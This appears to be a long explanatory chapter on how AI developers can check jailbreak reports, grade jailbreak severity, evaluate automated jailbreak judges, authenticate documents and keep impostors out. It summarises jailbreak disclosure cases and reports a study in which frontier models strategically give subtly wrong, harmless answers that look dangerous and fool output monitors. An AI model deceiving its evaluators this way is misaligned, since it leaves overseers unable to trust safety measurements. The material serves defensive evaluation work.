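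Staff can also ask who gains from a report, but only to decide how thoroughly to check it. Amazon had conflicting interests. Roytburg put its investment in Anthropic at about $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed, but Amazon also sells competing models. An analyst could use those facts to explain either an honest warning or an attempt to hurt a competitor.

A developer should have the test accounts, the weaker models and the experts' phone numbers ready before a report arrives. Staff could then probably reproduce a simple jailbreak and run a first comparison within the 90 minutes that Anthropic had. They would be unlikely to finish the expert review in that time, so they might need a temporary measure until it is done.

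### Scoring severity

After the withdrawal, Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version at the start of July. The draft covers only cyberattacks. Its five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0, for a finding of no concern, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

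Staff score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results. The table shows two sets of scores for the hospital report, one if weaker models can do the same thing and one if they cannot.

| Criterion | What raises the score | If weaker models succeed | If weaker models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | Zero, so the scoring stops at CJS-0 | High, if the output would speed up an expert's work |
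| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and kinds of attack | No score needed | Zero, if it works on this flaw alone |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs less effort and skill to use it | No score needed | High, because one prompt produces working code |
| Discoverability | Other people can get hold of the technique more easily | No score needed | Uncertain, because the stranger may have shared it |

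Under this scheme, a jailbreak can work perfectly and still rate CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero on capability gain because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

This makes the comparison with weaker models the obvious target for anyone who wants to create false reassurance. A dishonest employee could reduce the score to zero by giving those models a hint, whatever the other criteria showed. A second team should therefore repeat any comparison that ends the scoring. The baseline can also drift if one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, because jailbreaks of other developers' models then look less serious.

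A jailbreak technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter has kept it secret, so someone posing as a well-known researcher could make it seem less urgent. Staff should confirm a reporter's identity before treating them as trusted.

The total sets a minimum level. Staff may raise the level, for instance if they have no quick fix, but they may not lower it. This rule keeps an executive who wants to release a model on time from getting the level lowered. It also makes false alarms easier to cause, because an attacker can talk staff into raising the level.

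CNAS proposed four criteria a few days before Anthropic proposed its own. Three are similar to Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It separates a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that survives a long conversation or lets the model carry out a lengthy task by itself. This seems worth adding for models that act as agents. CNAS also wanted government agencies to reproduce new jailbreaks and test them across the industry's models, so that officials would not have to rely on the reporter or the developer.

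By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and compared the system to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The comparison may not reassure everyone, since the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, distrust CVSS scores and use four plain severity labels instead.

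A shared scale leaves open who should apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers, who generally grade reports about their own models, have a reason to grade them low. They suggest that developers may also fear creating a record that could help someone sue them. Both have reported jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected developer.

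Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on December 5, relays a researcher's claim that a jailbreak still works and that the company does not answer emails about it. The researcher had described several such techniques in July with collaborators from SEI CERT, a long-established centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. This is one person's account, but Anthropic could test whether the jailbreak works by running the prompts.

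### Answers that only look dangerous

A jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards sometimes produces a useless answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them harmless. They do this even when they have other options. More capable models did it more convincingly, and the behaviour varied unpredictably between models from the same family.

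These answers fooled every monitor in the study that judged a model by its output. An honest researcher who is not a chemist could easily make the same mistake, because they cannot tell a working procedure from one with a wrong temperature and would have good reason to report either. A dishonest reporter could deliberately submit a useless answer, knowing that the developer's own software would probably judge it dangerous. Staff who have seen many fake answers may make the opposite error and assume that a real one is fake.

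The researchers had more success with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer. The probes reliably detected the false answers, including on tasks where the researchers could verify the outcome. A developer can use probes on its own model, but an outsider cannot use them on a model whose weights are private. A probe could help staff decide which reports an expert should read first. Closing a report because of a probe alone would be risky, since a model might make an honest mistake in one answer and answer correctly on the next attempt.

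Before these models existed, *“Not Aligned” is Not “Malicious”* (2024) warned that automated judges could count invented, unworkable instructions as successful jailbreaks. It called human reviewers the gold standard, but slow and expensive.

Judges have improved, and their design makes a large difference. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The harder set contained 330 answers in which the model had not refused, 73 of which people had labeled successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge, which prompts a language model for a single overall verdict, agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successful were failures.

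The best judge, JADES, agreed with people 95.2% of the time on the same set. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions, finds the sentences that address each one, and scores them separately. It wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the failed attempts, but false alarms can still outnumber correct ones when harmful answers are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 answers were harmful, a judge with that error rate that caught all 20 would also flag about 38 harmless answers.

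Mu's results may overstate how well the judges perform. The answers came from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and the paper did not separately test answers with the kind of subtle errors that *Strategic Dishonesty* describes. The team that built JADES also created one of the two sets, although JADES came first on both. For now, a developer can use a structured judge to sort reports, but should have an expert check any answer that could change a safety decision.

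### When reports arrive faster than staff can read them

An attacker may be able to keep reviewers from reading good reports by sending enough bad ones, even if none of them is convincing. Something close to this happened to the maintainers of curl, which has perhaps thirty billion installations. *High-Quality Chaos*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes how junk reports intensified during 2025 and early 2026, until the project stopped paying for reports.

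The payments had worked well at first. The project's bug bounty, which began in April 2019 and paid people for finding security flaws, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but Stenberg said when announcing the closure that the share fell below 5% in 2025. Reviewers then had to read more than twenty reports to find each real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. Many of the extra reports described flaws that AI tools had invented, and some took a long time to disprove.

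Before ending the bounty on January 31, 2026, the maintainers tried less drastic remedies. LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, reported that Stenberg added a form asking people to declare whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

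In March the project went back to its old reporting site, HackerOne, without the rewards. By late April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15–16%, although reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Removing the money probably discouraged some junk reports, since curl had suffered more than other projects that paid for reports. But AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, so ending the bounty may explain only part of the recovery.

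Accurate reports then became a burden too. By May the project was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users but acknowledged it was too early to be sure. Since October 26 the project has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that others can help assess them.

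In November an automated Anthropic service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described. An attacker could do this deliberately by sending an AI developer a false jailbreak report with a "fix" that weakens a safeguard. Staff should therefore test a proposed fix as carefully as the report.

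But ignoring the service would have been a mistake. An Anthropic researcher had also used it to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, a bug that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. This is why Stenberg objects to advice to "ignore the slop."

Curl's flood of bad reports came mostly from people who wanted money or trusted an unreliable tool, and there is no sign that anyone organised them. The case shows how a flood affects reviewers, but not how likely an attacker is to cause one. AI developers have more staff than curl, which should help. But a curl maintainer can often run a short program to see whether a bug exists, while checking a jailbreak report may require a biologist.

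A developer can reduce the work of checking reports by requiring each one to include the full prompts, the model version and a short summary in the reporter's own words. Software can then run the prompts, and staff can start with the reports whose prompts reproduce the problem. Reports from people with a good record can go first, as long as staff also read a random sample of the rest. Otherwise a newcomer with a true warning might wait indefinitely. Staff should track the size of the backlog and the share of reports they confirm, because a sudden change in either could be the first sign that someone is deliberately flooding them with reports.

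Deciding whether to pay for reports is harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to offer rewards all year, partly because a researcher with no legitimate buyer may sell a jailbreak to criminals or publish it. But Stenberg found that rewards attracted people who exaggerated or invented flaws. Anthropic's reporting scheme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Paying only for severe jailbreaks that staff have reproduced might be a reasonable compromise. However, curl's rewards also went to confirmed vulnerabilities, and it still received junk reports, so a developer should make sure it can reject bad reports with little effort before it offers rewards.

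## Authenticating documents and outside studies

Staff can check a jailbreak report by running the prompts, but they cannot check a leaked memo, an incident record or somebody else's survey that way. They could repeat a scientific study, but rarely before the decision is due. Instead, they have to find out where such evidence came from and whether it fits with other records. Investigators did this, sometimes very late, with forged papers about a uranium sale, a review of a weedkiller's safety, and a study of how AI affects scientific research.

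### The Niger uranium documents

In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. In February 2002 the service sent a second report, with what it said was the text of an agreement for 500 tons a year. The extra detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Analysts at the State Department remained doubtful, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and Iraq would probably have been caught.

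On October 9, 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the uranium deal and asked for help authenticating them. The journalist's source wanted 15,000 euros. A State Department analyst distrusted the papers almost immediately. One of them described a military campaign against the world's major powers by an alliance that included both Iraq and Iran, and it had the same stamp as the uranium papers.

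CIA staff apparently picked up copies of the documents at a meeting on October 16 and filed them in a vault. CIA analysts did not ask for the documents because they believed they already had the text. They received copies on January 16, 2003, but by January 28 they had not determined whether the documents were genuine. That day, President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

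The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was inspecting Iraq for the United Nations, received the documents on February 4 and told American officials on March 3 that they were forgeries. On March 7, its director general explained to the Security Council how inspectors had reached that conclusion, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Inspectors had questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger. Both denied the sale, but they might also have denied a real one. The inspectors got more useful evidence by obtaining genuine correspondence from Niger's government and comparing its "form, format, contents and signatures" with those of the suspect papers.

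Some of the mistakes were easy to find. The document describing the agreement mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," although that date was a Friday, and cited an outdated legal provision. Sources told CNN (2003) that a letter dated October 2000 had the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. The CIA accepted the finding on March 11, in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

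In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. This seemed to be separate confirmation, but on March 4, 2003, the Americans learned that France had based its view on the same documents.

The forgeries did not show that Iraq had never looked for uranium, and the IAEA promised to follow up any new evidence. They were also a small part of the case for war, in which American analysts gave more weight to Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. The comparison is limited for an AI developer mainly because this forger was careless. A more careful one would have checked the dates, and forgers can now use a language model to catch such errors before they send anything. Niger's government also had genuine letters to share, whereas a rival company is unlikely to give a competitor its internal memos to compare with a leaked one.

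### The glyphosate review

A real study by real scientists can mislead readers about who produced it. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by three scientists from outside Monsanto, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, "does not pose a health risk to humans".

In 2017 a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee proposed that Monsanto write a new paper and said outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

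People went on citing the review. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes placed it in the top 0.1% of cited academic work on glyphosate. They found that public health bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had cited it without a caveat even after 2017. Health New Zealand still cited it in guidelines from 2024, according to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*.

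Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review on July 25, 2025. Martin van den Berg, its co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that this was the first complaint to reach him directly. The editors finished their inquiry in a month and published the retraction in November. Van den Berg objected that Monsanto employees appeared to have co-written the review without being named. He also criticised the authors for basing their conclusions about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies were available. ScienceAlert's *Retracted* quotes his complaint that nobody could tell which parts the employees had written.

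The retraction remains contested. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, points out that the acknowledgments thanked the company's scientists for "significant contributions". Williams's college said in 2017 it had found no evidence of a breach of its ghostwriting policy. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that van den Berg identified no scientific error. It adds that the missing studies belonged to other companies, and that later reviewers with access to them reached similar conclusions.

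One of those later reviews, published in 2015 by Helmut Greim and others, is now in question too. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the review's publisher is examining ghostwriting claims about it and another review, whose authors deny them. Greim also signed the editorial by Borgert and colleagues. If Monsanto's staff also wrote these reviews, several apparently independent sources would be a single source.

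Hidden authorship does not make a paper's conclusion false. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2017) said its assessment of glyphosate would stand even if Monsanto had ghostwritten the reviews in question, two of which it had considered. Health Canada said it had evaluated the primary data itself, according to DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025). Regulators that evaluated the primary data were less exposed to a misleading review, although companies supply many of the underlying safety studies when they apply for approval.

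An AI developer could be on either side of such a case. A rival might secretly write a study that exaggerates the dangers of the developer's model, or the developer's own staff might draft a reassuring one for friendly academics to sign. In the second case, the executives deciding whether to release the model would mistake the company's own opinion for an outside check.

### The disowned MIT paper

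In November 2024, a second-year doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a paper on the effects of giving an AI tool to scientists at a US firm with more than 1,000 researchers. The student reported that teams using the tool discovered 44% more new materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*. AI developers need similar evidence because their frameworks call for assessing whether models can speed up research.

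The paper had not passed peer review, but it spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that two leading MIT economists praised it, and that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it. The paper did not name the company, so readers could not ask the company whether the experiment had taken place.

According to ITC.ua's *MIT retracts article on the benefits of AI in scientific research*, doubts began when an outsider with a degree in materials science asked MIT professors how the AI tool worked and how it had led to the discoveries. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, took their own concerns to the university. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025. On May 16, it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the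 provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

MIT cited privacy law and did not publish its detailed findings, so the public record does not show whether the student invented the data or what else went wrong. The site that hosted the paper removed it over doubts about the data and "incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements", according to an editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). An institutional review board is a committee that approves research on people. Anyone planning to rely on the paper could have asked for proof of approval and checked it with the university, which is much easier than auditing the data.

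### Six checks

Suppose a developer is about to decide whether its new model needs strong biological safeguards. An executive receives a PDF of an unpublished university study. In the study, 25 novices who used the developer's current model to plan laboratory work did no better than 25 who used a search engine. A newspaper and a think tank have cited the result. If the result is false, the developer might release the new model with safeguards that are too weak.

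1. **Trace the original.** Staff should get the study from its authors and compare it with the PDF, because someone may have changed a number along the way. They should also read it in the original language. When the State Department translated the Niger papers, the translation lost some of the signs of forgery. Summaries can introduce errors too. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", but Retraction Watch wrote "possibly", which is a different and weaker category.

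2. **Check details against independent records.** Staff can look up the authors' jobs, the dates and any rules that the study cites. The developer also has its own records, which a forger may not be able to see. If the novices supposedly used a version of the model in March that was not available until April, something is wrong. A single error proves little, since people misdate real documents, but several unrelated errors are hard to explain innocently.

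3. **Obtain the raw data.** Here that means each participant's score and conversations with the model, with names removed. Staff can recalculate the results and look for the same conversations in the developer's logs, if it keeps them. Even without the data, they can test some of the arithmetic. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 5, the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. It could be 3.44 or 3.48, but an average of 3.47 is impossible. This check, known as the GRIM test, stops working for averages with two decimal places once there are 100 or more people.

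4. **Confirm with the named institution.** Staff should find the university's number for themselves, because the one in the PDF may lead to the forger, and even a video call can be fake. They should ask the review board whether it approved this study, and the department whether the authors work there. A rival company would probably deny a leaked memo whether or not it was real, so a denial from an interested party needs other evidence behind it.

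5. **Establish funding and authorship.** "Who paid for this?" is too narrow a question. Staff should also ask who wrote the first draft, who held the data and who could have stopped publication. They should put the same questions to critics. Borgert and colleagues object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research. That is a reason to check the research carefully, but it does not change what the Monsanto emails contain.

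6. **Find out whether several sources share one origin.** Staff should follow each citation back until it reaches somebody who saw the evidence directly. If the newspaper and the think tank both relied on the PDF, the executive has one study and no confirmation of it.

Staff can run the checks at the same time, and it makes sense to call the university on the first day because it may be slow to reply. The same checks work on other evidence, though the useful records differ.

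| Evidence | Original to request | Records to compare it with | What could still mislead staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked memo | The file or email itself, not a screenshot | Job titles, meeting dates and project names from other sources | A real memo about a plan the company later dropped |
| Incident record | System logs exported by the affected organisation | The developer's usage logs, police or regulatory filings | A real incident that a different model caused |
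| Survey | The full questionnaire and individual answers | The polling firm's records of whom it invited | Real respondents who lied, or software posing as people |

A forged signature is reason to discard a document, although its central claim could still be true. If a company hid its part in writing a study, staff can still use data they have verified, but should stop treating the study as independent. If the authors refuse to share their data, staff should note next to the result in the executive's summary that it remains unverified. The authors may have good reasons, such as a promise to participants, so staff could offer to inspect the data on the university's computers.

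### What signatures and content credentials prove

A digital signature can complete part of the first check in seconds. Software runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma produces a different string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. The signer then uses a private key to sign the string, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If it is valid, the file has not changed since somebody used that key to sign it.

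Many organisations' mail servers sign outgoing email automatically, so if a supposed government memo arrived as an attachment, the original message may show whether it came from the agency's server. A screenshot of the email doesn't include the signature. Even a valid signature shows only that the server handled the message, since an intruder might have sent it from an official's account.

Content credentials are signed records of a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the open standard for them, which covers documents, images, video and audio. A camera or editing program attaches a record of when and how the file was made, any later changes and whether AI was involved. Software can then check that the file still matches the record and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

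The signer is usually the camera or program, so a credential may not identify the person who used it. The core standard leaves out personal identity to protect privacy, though optional extensions can add it. The recorded history may also have gaps, because a program that doesn't support credentials can alter a file without recording the change. If someone then opens the file in a program that supports them, the new signer implicitly vouches for the earlier edit.

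No credential can show that a file's content is true, as C2PA acknowledges. Someone could print a forged memo, photograph it with a trusted camera and get a valid credential for the photograph. Credentials would have done little about the glyphosate review, since a company employee can write text that an academic pastes into a new document and signs. The MIT student could also have signed a spreadsheet of unreliable data. A signature from Niger's foreign ministry would have been harder to fake, but a missing signature would not have been evidence of forgery in 2000, when few governments signed their letters this way.

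A missing credential is still weak evidence of forgery, because people can remove credentials, and an employee leaking a real memo may do so to avoid being identified. When asked whether people should distrust files without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe." Signatures are more useful on evidence a developer commissions itself, because it can ask contractors and outside testers to sign their reports with keys that staff have confirmed in advance. Staff would then have a good reason to call the contractor or tester named on an unsigned report.

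### When the decision is urgent

A developer who must decide tonight could reasonably object that there is no time for any of these checks, and some of them are slow. MIT took about three months after its review to make a public statement, and the journal's inquiry into the glyphosate review took one month, which is longer than many release decisions take.

But much of the delay in these cases came before anyone started checking. The glyphosate emails were public for eight years before van den Berg received a complaint. The Niger papers sat in a CIA vault for three months, although a State Department analyst had found a reason to doubt them in about a day. Checking what day of the week July 7, 2000 was takes less than a minute.

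Staff who have only a few hours can request the original file, check any signatures, look up names and dates, search their own logs and call the named institution. They should not treat a document as genuine just because it passes these checks, which mostly catch careless forgers. They can tell the decision-maker which checks remain and whether the decision would change if the document were false. A developer can save time by keeping a list of contacts at universities, government agencies and testing organisations, and by asking for raw data when it first hears of an important study.

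Requiring full authentication before acting would be dangerous, because a frightened employee with a true warning may have only a photograph of a screen. Staff can sometimes test a claim before they authenticate the document. If an unsigned memo warns that the developer's model will explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in a particular way, staff can try that request under secure conditions while a colleague investigates the memo. If the model complies, the developer needs to fix a safeguard, even if the memo is forged.

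## Keeping impostors out of the company and its conversations

Staff who check a document or a jailbreak report usually end up trusting someone, such as the colleague who ran the test or the official who answered the phone. An impostor can exploit this by getting a job at the developer or by posing as someone staff already trust.

### What AI companies have reported

Constantin reported that Anthropic told investors about job applicants with false identities and said it expected to "continue to be targeted". AI companies have been recruiting people to deal with such threats. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025.

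The companies have changed their offices too. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off some areas with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates its private meeting rooms from those for visitors. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures show that the companies are worried, but not how many impostors have applied or whether any got in.

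Some threats come from people who use their real names. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Prosecutors accuse the engineer of secret recording, not of using a false identity, so a passport check would not have helped. Executives often used the room to discuss the company's capabilities and its dealings with government, and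 an attacker could learn from a recording what kind of evidence those executives find convincing.

Impostors have also targeted people outside the companies. In *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the security firm Proofpoint describes a hacking group that it calls TA419 and believes is aligned with China. In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military's use of Claude. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and as a well-known economist. The emails invited experts to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls.

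*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes a campaign in which the hackers' first message did not ask for a password. Once the target replied, the hackers sent a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in window. The victim was dealing partly with Microsoft's real service behind this window, and could enter a password and a one-time code while the hackers captured the session. Proofpoint did not identify any victims or directly link the emails to the Chinese government, which denies hacking. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hackers targeted fewer than ten people, and that Proofpoint inferred they wanted to know how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology.

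The known aims in these cases were access and information, and nobody has shown that the people involved wanted to change a safety decision. But a hacker who took over a real expert's account could use it to send a developer false evidence.

### How North Korean workers get hired

The best-documented false applicants are North Korean programmers who take remote jobs at American companies and send their wages to the government in North Korea. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced an indictment, two arrests, searches of suspected "laptop farms" in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. An FBI official said the authorities had charged 14 people and carried out operations at more than 40 suspected farms. In *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, Greig (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that two Americans helped a group of North Koreans earn over $3 million from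 about 70 companies, including some in cybersecurity. The two allegedly took part from 2019 to 2026.

In an earlier, larger case, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million.

Each stage of hiring can look normal to an employer who checks it separately.

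| Stage | What the employer sees | What is really happening | What may expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | A qualified American | The worker has stolen, bought or borrowed an identity, and paid freelancers may send the applications | Other applicants have used the same phone number or résumé text |
| Interview | A plausible person on camera | A paid stand-in may be answering the questions | The new employee looks or sounds different, or cannot recall the interview |
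| Background check | A clean record | The record belongs to the real owner of the identity | A former manager does not recognise the applicant's photograph |
| Fingerprints and drug test | Satisfactory results | A paid helper provides the samples | The person who gives the samples is not the person from the interview |
| Laptop delivery | An American address and internet connection | A helper keeps the laptop at home while the worker controls it from abroad | A late change of address, or remote-control software |
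| Daily work | Acceptable work | The worker may pass it to cheaper freelancers | The employee avoids meetings or cannot explain the work |

The impostors' helpers are the hardest part to defend against. Greig quotes an FBI warning that North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and submit fingerprints. The FBI also warned that the North Koreans are seeking identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a US security clearance.

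KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognise online scams, hired one of these workers in 2024. It held four video interviews and compared the applicant with the photograph on the application, which had been altered with AI. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person. The new employee's laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security staff detected this through monitoring and isolated the laptop within about half an hour, and the company reported that it had lost no data.

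Most of these workers want a salary, which gives them a reason to do the job quietly. Someone who wanted to falsify a capability assessment would need a particular job. The people who design such tests often know one another, so someone posing as a researcher might have trouble finding references. An impostor could probably become a contractor or an IT administrator more easily. The schemes are good evidence that ordinary remote hiring can fail, but weak evidence that anyone is trying to reach a safety team this way.

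### The fake meeting at Arup

An impostor may need to pass as an employee for only an hour. In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in London. It asked for a secret transaction, and the worker suspected fraud. The worker then joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and no longer doubted the request.

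A worker joined a video meeting in which everyone else was fake, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $26 million). The worker discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage of the real people. The worker had little chance to question the other participants. Asking a participant to turn their head might have exposed a recording like this, but it is a poor defence against newer software that can alter a face during a live call.

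A release usually needs more than one person's approval, so an attacker could not copy this fraud exactly. But an attacker might use a fake meeting to persuade an engineer to send out a confidential test, or to tell the release committee that a senior colleague had withdrawn an objection. This deception might also take longer to discover, because no money would be missing from the accounts.

### Checking identity three times

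A developer can check a person's identity when they apply, on their first day, and when they move to a more sensitive job. FBI guidance from January 2025 recommends verifying the identity of remote workers during interviews, when they start and throughout their employment, and doing as much of the hiring as possible in person.

When someone applies, staff can search for reused phone numbers and résumé text, and look up former employers' contact details themselves. They should tell applicants that they will keep a photograph from the interview. At least one interview for any job that involves safety evidence should be in person. If that is impossible, a trusted local partner, such as an embassy or a law firm, could inspect the applicant's identity document and confirm that the person holding it is the one on the call.

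On the first day, someone who interviewed the new employee should meet them, compare them with the photograph, and hand over the laptop. This would hinder most of the schemes in the table, because the stand-in from the interview would have to turn up for work. It would not stop a helper who was willing to take the job full time and follow instructions.

The third check matters because people change jobs within a company. Someone hired to maintain the billing system may have faced only light checks, and a year later could move to the team that stores test results. Staff should treat the move like a new application. The same applies to contractors, including the company that runs the trial of novices in the running example. The developer can write these checks into the contract and occasionally ask to meet the people doing the work.

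Repeated checks help most when an impostor cannot beat them all the same way. If three independent checks each caught 70% of impostors, only about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would pass all three. But if the same paid helper could beat every check, up to 30% would pass. The checks should therefore use different evidence, such as a document, a former colleague and a meeting in person.

The evidence for all this comes from investigators' experience and from cases like KnowBe4's. No controlled study shows how many impostors an in-person meeting would deter. But the meeting is a small burden compared with the harm a false employee could do, and new staff have to collect a laptop anyway.

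### Confirming requests through a second channel

A second channel is a way of reaching someone that does not depend on the message being checked, such as a phone number staff already had on file. Another person copied into the conversation is not a second channel, because that person may be an impostor too. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that Iranian hackers have posed as several people at once in the same exchange.

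In the running example, a government official phones to ask for a delay. The employee who answers should write down the caller's name, agency and request, then say that company policy requires calling back. The employee then phones the agency's main number or a contact from the developer's own list and asks for the official. When the official answers, the employee should confirm both that the official called and what the official asked for, because an impostor might have heard about a genuine call and followed it with a false one.

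Officials sometimes cannot discuss the evidence on an ordinary line, so the developer should agree in advance which employees can receive classified information and how agencies will reach them. It also needs deputies for nights and holidays. The developer should have agency phone numbers ready, because it may have only 90 minutes to respond, as Anthropic had in June 2026. If nobody at the agency answers, the decision-maker should be told that the request is unconfirmed, and may still choose a holding measure.

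Impostors have imitated very senior officials. In mid-2025, someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the messaging service Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and sent AI-generated voice messages to at least two of them. A State Department cable suggested that the impostor was probably trying to obtain information or access to accounts.

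Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also help. In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received calls from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive and wanted help with a secret deal. The executive asked for the title of a book that the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. But an attacker may know more than staff expect. Testers who attacked an outside system used by Anthropic reached meeting notes and pay details within 12 hours, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). An attacker might also learn the answers from a recorder in a conference room, so staff should still call back to verify an important request.

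Calling back makes sense, and some striking cases support it. The Arup worker discovered the fraud by contacting head office, and could have done so before sending the money. We can't tell from these cases how often employees remember to call when a supposed superior is in a hurry. Executives should therefore tell staff that nobody will get into trouble for calling back, and thank the first employee who calls to check a request from them.

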